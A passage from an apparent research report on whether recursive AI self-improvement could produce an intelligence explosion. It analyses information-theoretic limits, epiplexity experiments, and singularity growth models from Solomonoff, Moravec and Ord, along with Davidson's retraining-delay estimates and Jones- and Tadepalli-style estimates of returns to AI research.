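This makes "closed" ambiguous. A proof checker is outside the model but can run on the same computer, and it adds little Kolmogorov complexity because its rules fit in a fairly short program. A telescope is outside both the model and the computer, so a data centre cut off from the rest of the world could contain proof checkers but no working telescope. The experiments on model collapse had neither, so their results apply to models that receive no corrections and don't show that a disconnected data centre could not improve its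 models.

The quality of the test then limits the improvement. Zenil points out that a checker that is also a trained model can decay in the same way as the model it checks. If the checker is fixed but crude, the model can exploit its flaws, which Reed called the Goodhart singularity.

Zenil's own remedy is to combine language models with a search for short programs that could have generated the data. Such a search favours explanations over resemblance, since two sequences that look very different may come from the same rule. The data processing inequality applies to every way of processing data, including a search through programs, so the first version is wrong to claim that this method escapes it. If the search improves a system's predictions, it does so by making better use of information the system already has. The inequality doesn't rule this out for neural networks either.

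### Skill from short rules

AlphaZero is the clearest example of a system that became highly skilled with almost no information from outside. It started with only the rules of chess and a learning algorithm, both short, and learned by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues note that it reached superhuman strength and that its network takes up megabytes. But anyone with the same rules, algorithm and random numbers could rerun the training and get the same network. If a short program generated those random numbers, the network's Kolmogorov complexity is close to that of the rules and algorithm, so by this measure training added almost no information.

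A perfect chess player could be an even simpler program, one that follows every possible line of play to the end. It would never choose a losing move from a position it could win or draw, and a competent programmer could write it in an afternoon. But it would be useless, because there are around 10^120 possible games, far too many to search. AlphaZero needed thousands of hours on specialised chips to develop a network that finds a good move quickly, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure that gain in speed.

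The same answer applies to self-improvement. In the online discussion *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity*, one commenter reduces the objection to the claim that a machine can build only machines it could already simulate, so there is no point in building them. The commenter replies that the new machine may run much faster than the simulation. A researcher who finishes a project in a week instead of a thousand years has gained something important, even if the resulting paper is the same.

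Yampolskiy describes an extreme version of this, in which a program could search all possible source code up to a certain length and adopt a version that it can prove to be better. It needs nothing from outside and is certain to find a provable improvement if one exists within that length. But there are about 10^60 possible programs of just 200 bits, and useful software is far longer, so the method is limited by computing power.

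Self-improvement could still stop. Yampolskiy also gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster. When applied to its own code, it might gain 20 per cent the first time and 3 per cent the second, and soon gain nothing. It stops because it has used up the improvements that its method can find. The logarithmic bound does not explain this, because faster code need not be more complex. Whether AI research would stop in the same way depends on how hard further improvements are to find, which neither theorem covers.

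### Information for an observer with limited computing power

Multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible if each has 300 digits. By Kolmogorov's measure, the primes give almost no new information to someone who has the product, because a short program would eventually find them. In practice, being told the primes would be very useful. A measure that reflects this has to account for how much computing the recipient can do.

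Finzi and colleagues proposed one in January 2026 and called it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. They start with a source of data, X, and a time limit, T. They then consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the possible data within that limit, and choose the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. It falls as the program's predictions improve, but a program that predicts better may be longer. The length of the program with the smallest total is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that the observer can learn. For that program, the second term measures what still looks random to the observer.

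Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign heads and tails equal probability, and longer programs do no better. A repeating pattern has little of either quantity. High epiplexity requires regularities that are worth learning but take many bits to describe.

Finzi and colleagues tested whether computation can create such regularities. They used elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell according to its own state and the states of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They compared three rules, using 100 million tokens of data:

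| Rule | Progress in training | Learnable structure | Remaining randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | Low | High |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | High | Medium |

The three programs are almost identical and need the same amount of computation. Rule 15 produces a simple pattern, and rule 30 produces what looks like noise. Rule 54 produces shapes that move and collide in partly predictable ways, and a model that learns to recognise these shapes makes better predictions. The computation has therefore given the model something to learn that was not apparent from the starting rows, even though anyone with the rule and enough time could derive it.

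The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, so the model could predict the position just by keeping track of the pieces. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer how the game might have reached it. Both formats contained the same games, but the second had higher epiplexity. Models trained on the second format were as good at chess puzzles as those trained on the first, and considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

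These results explain how synthetic data can help without violating either theorem, and they suggest which kind is worth producing. A model learns little from running a process that is easy to reverse, but a process that is hard to reverse may produce either structure or noise. Finzi and colleagues prove that good pseudorandom number generators, which stretch a short seed into a long string of apparently random digits, create a lot of randomness and almost no structure.

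The results on epiplexity do not show that a system can keep learning from itself indefinitely. The main theorem on the existence of high epiplexity guarantees only that it can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, so the evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments. Those experiments use neural networks to approximate the best program, and the simpler of the two estimation methods usually gives a figure several times higher than the other. High epiplexity also does not ensure that the structure is useful for any particular task. For example, a model could learn to predict rule 54 very well without getting better at designing AI systems.

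The measure also gives no fixed information threshold, because its result depends on the observer. In a further experiment with rule 54, models with more compute at first learned more about the moving shapes. Above a certain level of compute, the better solution was to learn the rule itself and apply it step by step, and the measured structure fell abruptly. This was a threshold in computing power, but it occurred in one artificial task, and crossing it made the solution simpler. Finzi and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon in natural data, where more compute should usually reveal more structure.

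### Facts that no computation supplies

The data processing inequality does place a firm limit on knowledge of contingent facts, which could have been otherwise. No amount of reasoning will reveal the result of a coin toss in another room, or a drug's side effects if the available data fits several possibilities equally well. A superintelligent system that knew only the country would be left with the same two possible cities as anyone else.

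Hutter points out that a library containing every possible book has zero information content. Similarly, a closed AI system could in principle write down every possible theory of a disease, including the correct one, but it would need observations to choose between them.

A system might need fewer observations than people do. Johannes Kepler worked out the shape of Mars's orbit mainly from measurements that Tycho Brahe had already made. The information was in Brahe's records before anyone extracted it. The inequality limits what a system can learn from existing data, but it does not determine how much similar knowledge remains unextracted, and people may have learned far less than the limit allows.

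Much of AI research is closer to chess than to medicine, because a data centre can test a new training method on stored text without outside help. The code, data and random numbers determine the result, although it may be impossible to predict without doing the training run. For skills that a program can test, Davidson's human-quality ceiling therefore comes from the computing power required, not from information theory. The inequality becomes relevant when success depends on the outside world, for example on how users behave or whether a new chip design works once manufactured.

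These distinctions make it hard to state a minimum amount of information for self-improvement. Mahoney, in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, guessed that the lower bound might be the complexity of the system's hardware or programming language, plus that of a model of its environment. He did not estimate the complexity of the environment model. A system that only proves theorems needs hardly any model of its environment, while one that runs a farm needs to know a lot about soil, weather and prices.

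Mahoney also wondered whether a simpler program could make up for missing knowledge with brute-force computation. It can if it has a reliable test for the right answer, but the number of possibilities it may have to try grows exponentially with the number of missing bits, from about a million for 20 bits to about 10^30 for 100. Without a test, a system can list both values of a single missing bit but cannot tell which is right.

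## Machines that shorten their own development time

A system that can test its own work still needs time to find, build and test each improvement. If each improvement shortens the time needed for the next, a very long series of them could fit into a short period. Solomonoff (1985) modelled this process in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, with machine researchers that speed up progress in the hardware they run on.

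### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff estimated that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every four years. He assumed the speed of this progress was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once a machine could solve problems about as well as a person, anyone with money could enlarge that community by buying more machines, because copying what one machine has learned to another costs very little.

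Let c be the size of the community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on machines, on a scale where R = 1 buys as much research capacity in a year, at the starting price, as the whole human community has. Then

dc/dt = R × x

d(log x)/dt = a × c

where log is the natural logarithm. The first equation adds new machines to the community, and the second makes the percentage growth of x proportional to the community's size. Solomonoff set a at 0.173, so that x would double every four years if the community never grew. Together the equations give

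dc/dt = a × (c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term outweighs the rest, so this is nearly the growth equation with an exponent of 2. The community becomes infinite in a finite time whenever R is above zero. Solomonoff calculated 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.)

Spending a hundredth as much therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, and any positive amount of spending eventually causes a singularity in the model. The equations contain no threshold level. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that the model implicitly starts when machines reach near-human ability and assumes that they add little to research before then. Human-level ability is a threshold in this model only because Solomonoff chose it as the starting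 point.

He also put a date on the result. He guessed that hardware as powerful as a brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would then cost $100 billion, but after forty years of falling prices they would cost $100 million. If $10 million a year is spent from then on, R is 0.1 and the "infinity point" comes about 11 years later, around 2036. Solomonoff conceded that "infinity is a bit high" and that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped working. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

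Even at c = 100, which Solomonoff's equations reach about six weeks before the infinity point, computing power per dollar doubles every two weeks. Someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time, but the equations have no term for the time it takes to make a chip. Solomonoff saw the continued fall in costs as the critical assumption, because past falls had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

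Ord restates the model with simpler numbers. AI takes over the work of doubling computing speed, the first doubling takes 2 years, and each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast. The next doublings take 1 year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, so infinitely many doublings take 4 years in total.

### How much faster each generation has to be

A singularity does not require development time to halve at every step. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) begins with a similar model, in which V is computer speed and W is the world's knowledge. Each unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so V = e^W. If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as actual computer speeds had. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dV/dt = V² and there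 is a singularity.

Moravec considered V = e^W too optimistic because, although a better sorting method and a better circuit multiply each other's benefits, new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He then tried weaker assumptions. If speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If the speed of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge, total computing power grows as W², and growth again reaches a singularity. He had expected growth between these two cases to be tame.

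In a second note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) looked for the boundary between growth that reaches a singularity and growth that does not. He found that a growth exponent barely above 1 only postpones the singularity, to t = 100 for 1.01 and t = 1,000 for 1.001. Growth at a rate of A × log A has no singularity, but growth at a rate of A × (log A)² does.

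A becomes infinite in a finite time only if its successive doubling times have a finite sum. If dA/dt = A × log A, the nth doubling takes about 1/n of a unit of time. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. If dA/dt = A × (log A)², the nth doubling takes a time proportional to 1/n², and these times have a finite sum.

The same arithmetic applies to generations of machines that design their successors. If the nth generation works n times as fast as the first, the total time grows without limit. If it works n² times as fast, all the generations together take only about 1.64 times as long as the first. By Ord's account, Moravec placed the exact boundary at n × log n × log(log n) and so on, with each new factor adding another nested logarithm. The n² rule requires far less speedup than doubling at every step, since the hundredth generation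 has to be 10,000 times as fast as the first, compared with about 6 × 10^29 times under doubling.

Kurzweil preferred the equation with a single logarithm. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, he found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. He compared knowledge to a network of n people. The network's value to each person rises only with log n, so its total value grows as n × log n. He also thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out anything faster.

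Sandberg questions both parts of this position. Kurzweil's earlier equations avoid a singularity because the resources for computing grow on a fixed exponential schedule. If more knowledge also led to more resources, as expected in a growing economy, the singularity would return. An infinity in a model is also a weak reason to reject it. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which mark the theories' limits, but the theories are still useful elsewhere. Sandberg would judge a growth model mainly by how well it fits the past and present. By that standard, Kurzweil's logarithm needs its own evidence, and a comparison with networks provides little.

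### Improvement that comes in steps

All these equations produce a singularity exactly when the integral of 1/f(A) is finite, where f(A) is the rate of improvement. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Because the integral runs to infinity, nobody can tell from measurements over a limited range whether a process meets the condition. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would rise about 3 trillionfold in two years but never reach infinity.

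Ord's main criticism of the equations is that they treat the feedback as continuous, so that every tiny improvement speeds up research at once. A model in the middle of training does not yet help to design its successor, and a better chip design helps nobody until a factory has made the chips. He therefore replaces the continuous equation with one that moves in steps:

next A = A + f(A)

If A starts at 1 and each step adds f(A) = A², the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity at t = 1. In the version with steps, A is finite after any number of steps, whatever f is, because each step adds a finite amount.

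The gains in this process arrive only at the end of each step, and the steps are not getting shorter. The doubling time still falls over the five steps, from the length of one step to less than a tenth of that, so a forecaster who extrapolated from it alone would wrongly predict an imminent singularity.

For singular growth, the steps themselves have to shorten. Ord borrows the term "generation time" from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and uses it for the time that one turn of the loop takes. He proves that growth in steps is singular if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

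1. The generation times have a finite sum.
2. The improvements add up to more than any finite amount.

Satisfying one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. If the first fails, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date, and if only the second fails, infinitely many turns fit into a finite time but A never passes some upper limit.

Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting at 1, A grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a 620-digit number within 2.1 units of time. There is no singularity, because the times have no finite sum. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 of a unit and adds only 1/n to A. A takes about 64 units of time to grow by 100, but it becomes infinite shortly before t = 101.

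For nearly all of those 101 units, the process without a singularity is vastly further ahead. Whether growth reaches a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast or dangerous an intelligence explosion would be, and Ord's theorem weakens the case for a singularity much more than the case for an explosion. Ord acknowledges that making AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

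### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. If no doubling in his version of Solomonoff's model can take less than 0.1 year, or about five weeks, the first five doublings still take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 years, for a total of 3.875 years. The sixth would take 0.0625 years without the limit, but it takes 0.1 year, as does every doubling after it.

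| Years from the start | Computing speed, no floor | Computing speed, floor of 0.1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.875 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | infinite | 64 |
| 5 | – | 65,536 |
| 6 | – | 67 million |

The two processes are identical for the first 3.875 years. After that, speed in the process with a floor doubles ten times a year, which multiplies it by about a thousand annually. This growth is exponential, but still much faster than anything in the history of computing. With a floor of one year, speed would double once a year from the second doubling on, which is only twice the starting pace and hardly an explosion. The length of the floor matters more here than whether the curve would have been singular without it.

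World population offers a partial precedent. Sandberg mentions several authors who fitted it to a curve of the form C/(T − t), which becomes infinite at date T, but population has been below the curve since 1970. One later model keeps growth dependent on the square of the population but removes the singularity by limiting how fast humans can reproduce. This biological limit cannot fully explain the slowdown, because birth rates were falling at the time and most families could have had more children than they did.

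Ord sketches how an intelligence explosion might unfold if each turn of the loop improves A by a fixed proportion:

- **Human pace.** People do all the research, and A grows exponentially.
- **Acceleration.** AI does more and more of the work, so the generation time falls and the growth rate rises.
- **Machine pace.** The generation time reaches its minimum, and A grows exponentially at a much higher rate.
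- **Saturation.** Room for improvement runs out, and A levels off.

During the acceleration phase, a model with a singularity might fit the data well. It would stop fitting once the generation time stopped falling, possibly long before AI reached any limit on intelligence. The steady exponential growth that follows assumes that each generation improves on the last by a fixed proportion. If better systems made larger proportional gains, growth would keep accelerating even at the minimum generation time, though it could never become infinite in a finite time. Growth would slow down if improvements became harder to find.

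The sketch describes what an explosion would look like if one happened. According to a summary of Ord's July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, with some emphasis on "probably".

### Chips, training runs and scaffolds

AI development contains many feedback loops of very different lengths. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the circuits of the most advanced chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months. Improving a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds.

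Solomonoff's loop includes making new chips, so it has one of the longest minimum times. Suppose a new generation of chips takes 18 months to design and 6 months to produce. Researchers who worked ten times as fast would cut the total from 24 months to 7.8. Infinitely fast researchers would cut it only to 6, unless they also found a quicker way to produce chips.

The shortest loops have a different weakness. A model that rewrites its own scaffold can repeat the loop thousands of times a day, but the model itself stays the same. Ord expects such a loop to find some improvements and then run out. It meets his theorem's condition on time more easily than most loops do, but probably fails the condition on total improvement. This is a judgement about current technology, and he reports no experiment that tests it.

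Training runs lie between these extremes, and they matter most for a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggest in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Ord discusses, that AI systems could shorten training itself. If each system made its successor slightly faster to train and to run, the generation time would keep falling. If the gains stayed large enough forever, growth would be singular. Eth and Davidson do not claim that such gains could continue forever, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

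Davidson studied the delay from training in more detail in a Forethought research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first ignored this delay and estimated how many times software efficiency would have to double before the pace of software progress doubled. His best guess was about five, though he thought it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

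Training adds a second stage to the cycle, so doubling the cycle's pace means halving the time each stage takes. Five doublings of efficiency halve software research time. A sixth allows developers to train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time on the same chips. The pace therefore doubles after every six doublings instead of five, and progress still accelerates. In a scenario where one doubling would have been enough, training raises the number to two, a much larger proportional change.

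Davidson also built a simple simulation that starts just after a company has trained AGI with 10^29 FLOP. Without retraining, the AI systems use all of that run's computing power for research and benefit from each discovery immediately. With retraining, they use half of it for research and half to keep training an improved model. The simulation gives the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite:

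| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, whereas going from five doublings to six in the calculation lengthens it by only about 20 per cent. The results differ because the calculation with six doublings assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs for as long as AI has been speeding up research. The simulation starts when software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025, but its first training run takes as long as 100 days, roughly the length of a leading run in 2025. The more suddenly AI takes over the research, the more retraining would delay the explosion. Davidson concluded that an explosion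 was unlikely to finish in under 10 months unless training runs had already become much shorter or improvements that need no retraining turned out to be large.

His result that progress keeps accelerating depends on being able to halve the training time repeatedly. Ten halvings would reduce a 100-day run to about two and a half hours. On the same chips, a run that short performs about a thousandth as much computation, so developers would need a thousandfold gain in efficiency just to train an equally capable model. They could also spread a run over more chips, but the delays that limit the size of a training run also limit how much time this can save. Forethought notes that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers cannot split up the work well enough.

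Some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways to run a finished model, need no new training run and can take effect almost immediately. Davidson thinks they might allow a very fast explosion if they are large, but Ord's doubts about scaffolds apply to some of them. The two views are compatible if these improvements give a few extra doublings between training runs and then run out. The length of a training run would then still determine the pace over several generations, though it would hardly matter if the improvements did not run out.

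Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Such reports would show whether generation times were falling, but not how far they could fall. A company that had cut its training runs from 100 days to 30 might eventually reach 3 days, or it might already be close to its minimum.

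## Whether each improvement pays for the next

A fast loop achieves little if each improvement yields less than the next one requires. An AI system can put its thinking into better algorithms or faster computers, which then supply more thinking. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) called this yield the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and treated its size as the main open question about Good's argument.

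He started with the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the total doubled every two minutes. The reaction was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late, when the products of fission decay. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had been enough on their own to give 1.0006 new neutrons for each one, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same return can therefore produce very different speeds of growth, depending on the time between generations.

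Yudkowsky described a range of views about what happens when AI systems reinvest their improvements. On the most pessimistic, a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so w units of work yield an improvement of only log w. Reinvestment then achieves almost nothing. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield an improvement of 6.908, and adding that to the original 1,000 raises the yield only to 6.915. On a middle view, AI systems join a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially, so growth speeds up gradually. On the most explosive view, AI systems could reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, which people have never been able to do, so human growth rates are a poor guide.

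Yudkowsky did not estimate the return for AI. Enrico Fermi had calculated that the Chicago pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make such an exact prediction about minds. More recent estimates use an equation that economists had already applied to research in general.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity. Applied to AI, it is

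dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort at a given moment, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work, since researchers working at the same time may try the same ideas. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

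The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers can keep doubling efficiency at equal intervals. If β is 1, they add the same amount of efficiency every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that ideas get harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research.

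Now suppose that AI systems take over all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips, Z. If they become twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research, so R = Z × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × Z^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the growth equation from the start of the report, with growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if p is above 1, or equivalently if λ is greater than β. The threshold for the returns to research, r = λ/β, is therefore 1.

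To keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate, research effort must rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) for every doubling of efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the effort that AI systems can supply, which is exactly enough if r is 1. If r is 0.8, the next doubling needs 2.4 times the effort to happen as quickly as the last, so it takes longer. It needs only 1.8 times the effort if r is 1.2, so it takes less time.

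The number of chips affects the starting pace but not r, so a company with a hundred times as many chips starts faster, and its progress still slows down if r is below 1.

For a worked example, let β be 1 and let the first doubling take six months. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and at r = 0.8 it takes 1.15 times as long. The years needed for a given gain are then:

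| Gain in efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 32-fold | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 1 million-fold | 50 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Infinite | never | never | 3.9 |

The column for r = 1.2 matches Davidson's best guess that the pace of software progress doubles after about five doublings of efficiency. But because β is 1 in that column, λ has to be 1.2, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the progress. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last and the whole series takes 7.5 years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply.

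The equation also treats the loop as continuous. Ord showed that singular growth, the last row of the table, requires the generation time to approach zero as well, so an r above 1 does not guarantee it.

### Returns in past research

Nobody has yet observed r for fully automated AI research, so economists estimate it from research by people. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have doubled about every 9.7 months since late 2022. Dividing 9.7 by 8.4 gives an r of about 1.15.

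Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this kind of comparison in their 2025 paper on the software intelligence explosion. They compared the doubling times of efficiency in particular fields with the growth of research inputs, and arrived at a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets this range beside estimates by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill:

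| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. Language models are also the most relevant field, and the one where researchers agree least about the numbers that go into the ratio. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of developing a model. On the input side, Cunningham and colleagues cite staff numbers that double or triple each year and a supply of chips that grows 3.3-fold. Taking logarithms and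 dividing gives these values of r:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Inputs double each year | Inputs grow 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 1.9 |

So a threefold yearly gain puts r above the threshold if research effort is measured in people and below it if effort is measured in chips. The right measure is presumably some mixture. Cunningham and colleagues would weight each input by its share of research spending, but they found no data on how much companies spend running AI models for research. They also consider estimates of efficiency since 2024 uncertain, because companies no longer publish enough about their training compute.

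Counting people is awkward too. An AI company's total staff includes salespeople and lawyers. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year, according to Tadepalli. Combined with the 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency that Tadepalli's calibration assumes, this would give an r above 4, which seems too high because the leading companies hired much faster and probably made many of the gains.

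### Good researchers and many researchers

Multiplying compute by efficiency also assumes that quantity can make up for quality. Tadepalli, an economist at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, and that enough copies of a mediocre AI system can replace an excellent one.

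Tadepalli's model separates *capability* from *efficiency*. It treats AI research as many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of tasks that AI systems can do at all, and efficiency is how much they get done on those tasks per unit of compute. As the level of AI technology, A, rises, efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

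The tasks that remain for people limit the total. If capability is α and there are L human researchers, then even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research effort above

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61. Automating half the tasks then allows at most 6 times the original research effort, and automating nine-tenths allows at most about 370 times. Davidson's 2023 model of training compute used the same kind of formula, with the power ranging from 1 to 3.

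Research can therefore stall for two reasons. If efficiency races ahead of capability, AI systems finish their own tasks almost for free and then everyone waits for the people. If capability races ahead of efficiency, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the number of artificial researchers does not grow. An explosion requires each of these returns to exceed 1:

- efficiency returns = λ × η/β
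- capability returns = λ × μ/((1 − σ) × β)

Tadepalli defines an "explosion" as growth whose rate keeps rising as the technology improves. In the long run, each 1 per cent rise in the level of technology must raise the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage, however small. In the model this always leads to singular growth. The smaller return determines how strongly growth accelerates in the long run, so even an enormous gain in capability cannot compensate for efficiency returns of 0.9. Research never becomes fully automatic in the model, but an explosion can still occur if the human share of the tasks shrinks quickly.

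### Putting numbers on both conditions

The individual exponents cannot be measured because the level of AI technology has no natural unit. But Tadepalli shows that each return, like r, equals a ratio of growth rates. Research effort, measured by staff, grows 2.4-fold a year, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 0.86. Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, a rate of 0.92. The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

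That 0.92 is a weighted average of four very different estimates:

| What got cheaper | Yearly gain | Weight | Efficiency returns from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an open model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
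| Training, counting only gains that do not depend on a model's scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The first row gets the most weight because the model is about the cost of running artificial researchers, not training them. That row covers only a few open models between April 2024 and November 2025.

The last row lowers the average considerably. It comes from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help large models more than small ones. Only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. Without this row, and with the other weights kept in proportion, the efficiency returns would be 1.26. One can argue for keeping it because a software explosion takes place on a fixed stock of chips, so its gains could not depend on ever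 larger models. But researchers already have large models, and a new method that works best at that scale would still help.

For capability, nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli works out the growth of the automated share indirectly:

1. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon": the length of task, in the time that a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
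2. About 46 per cent of this growth comes from better software and the rest from more training compute. Only the software part counts when the chips are fixed.
3. Judging by the lengths of METR's own tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people.
4. Combined with the growth of research staff and a σ of 0.61, this gives capability returns of 3.45.

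The result looks well above 1, but the third step is weak. It depends on how working time is distributed among long tasks, which Tadepalli estimates from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. None of them took more than 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can take months. METR also chose the tasks to test AI models, so their lengths may not match how AI researchers spend their time. Tadepalli acknowledges that no direct estimate of σ exists and takes the value from Epoch AI's GATE model.

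Fitting the same data from one hour upwards instead of four reduces the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0, which would mean that extra work on one task cannot make up for too little work on another, also reduces them to about 1.4. Making both changes reduces them to about 0.5.

To account for such doubts, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. In 95 per cent of them, the efficiency returns fell between 0.45 and 2.52. The same interval for the capability returns was much wider, from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent.

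The median capability return was 2.01, well below the 3.45 of the main calculation, because the ranges for σ and the task lengths extend mostly downwards.

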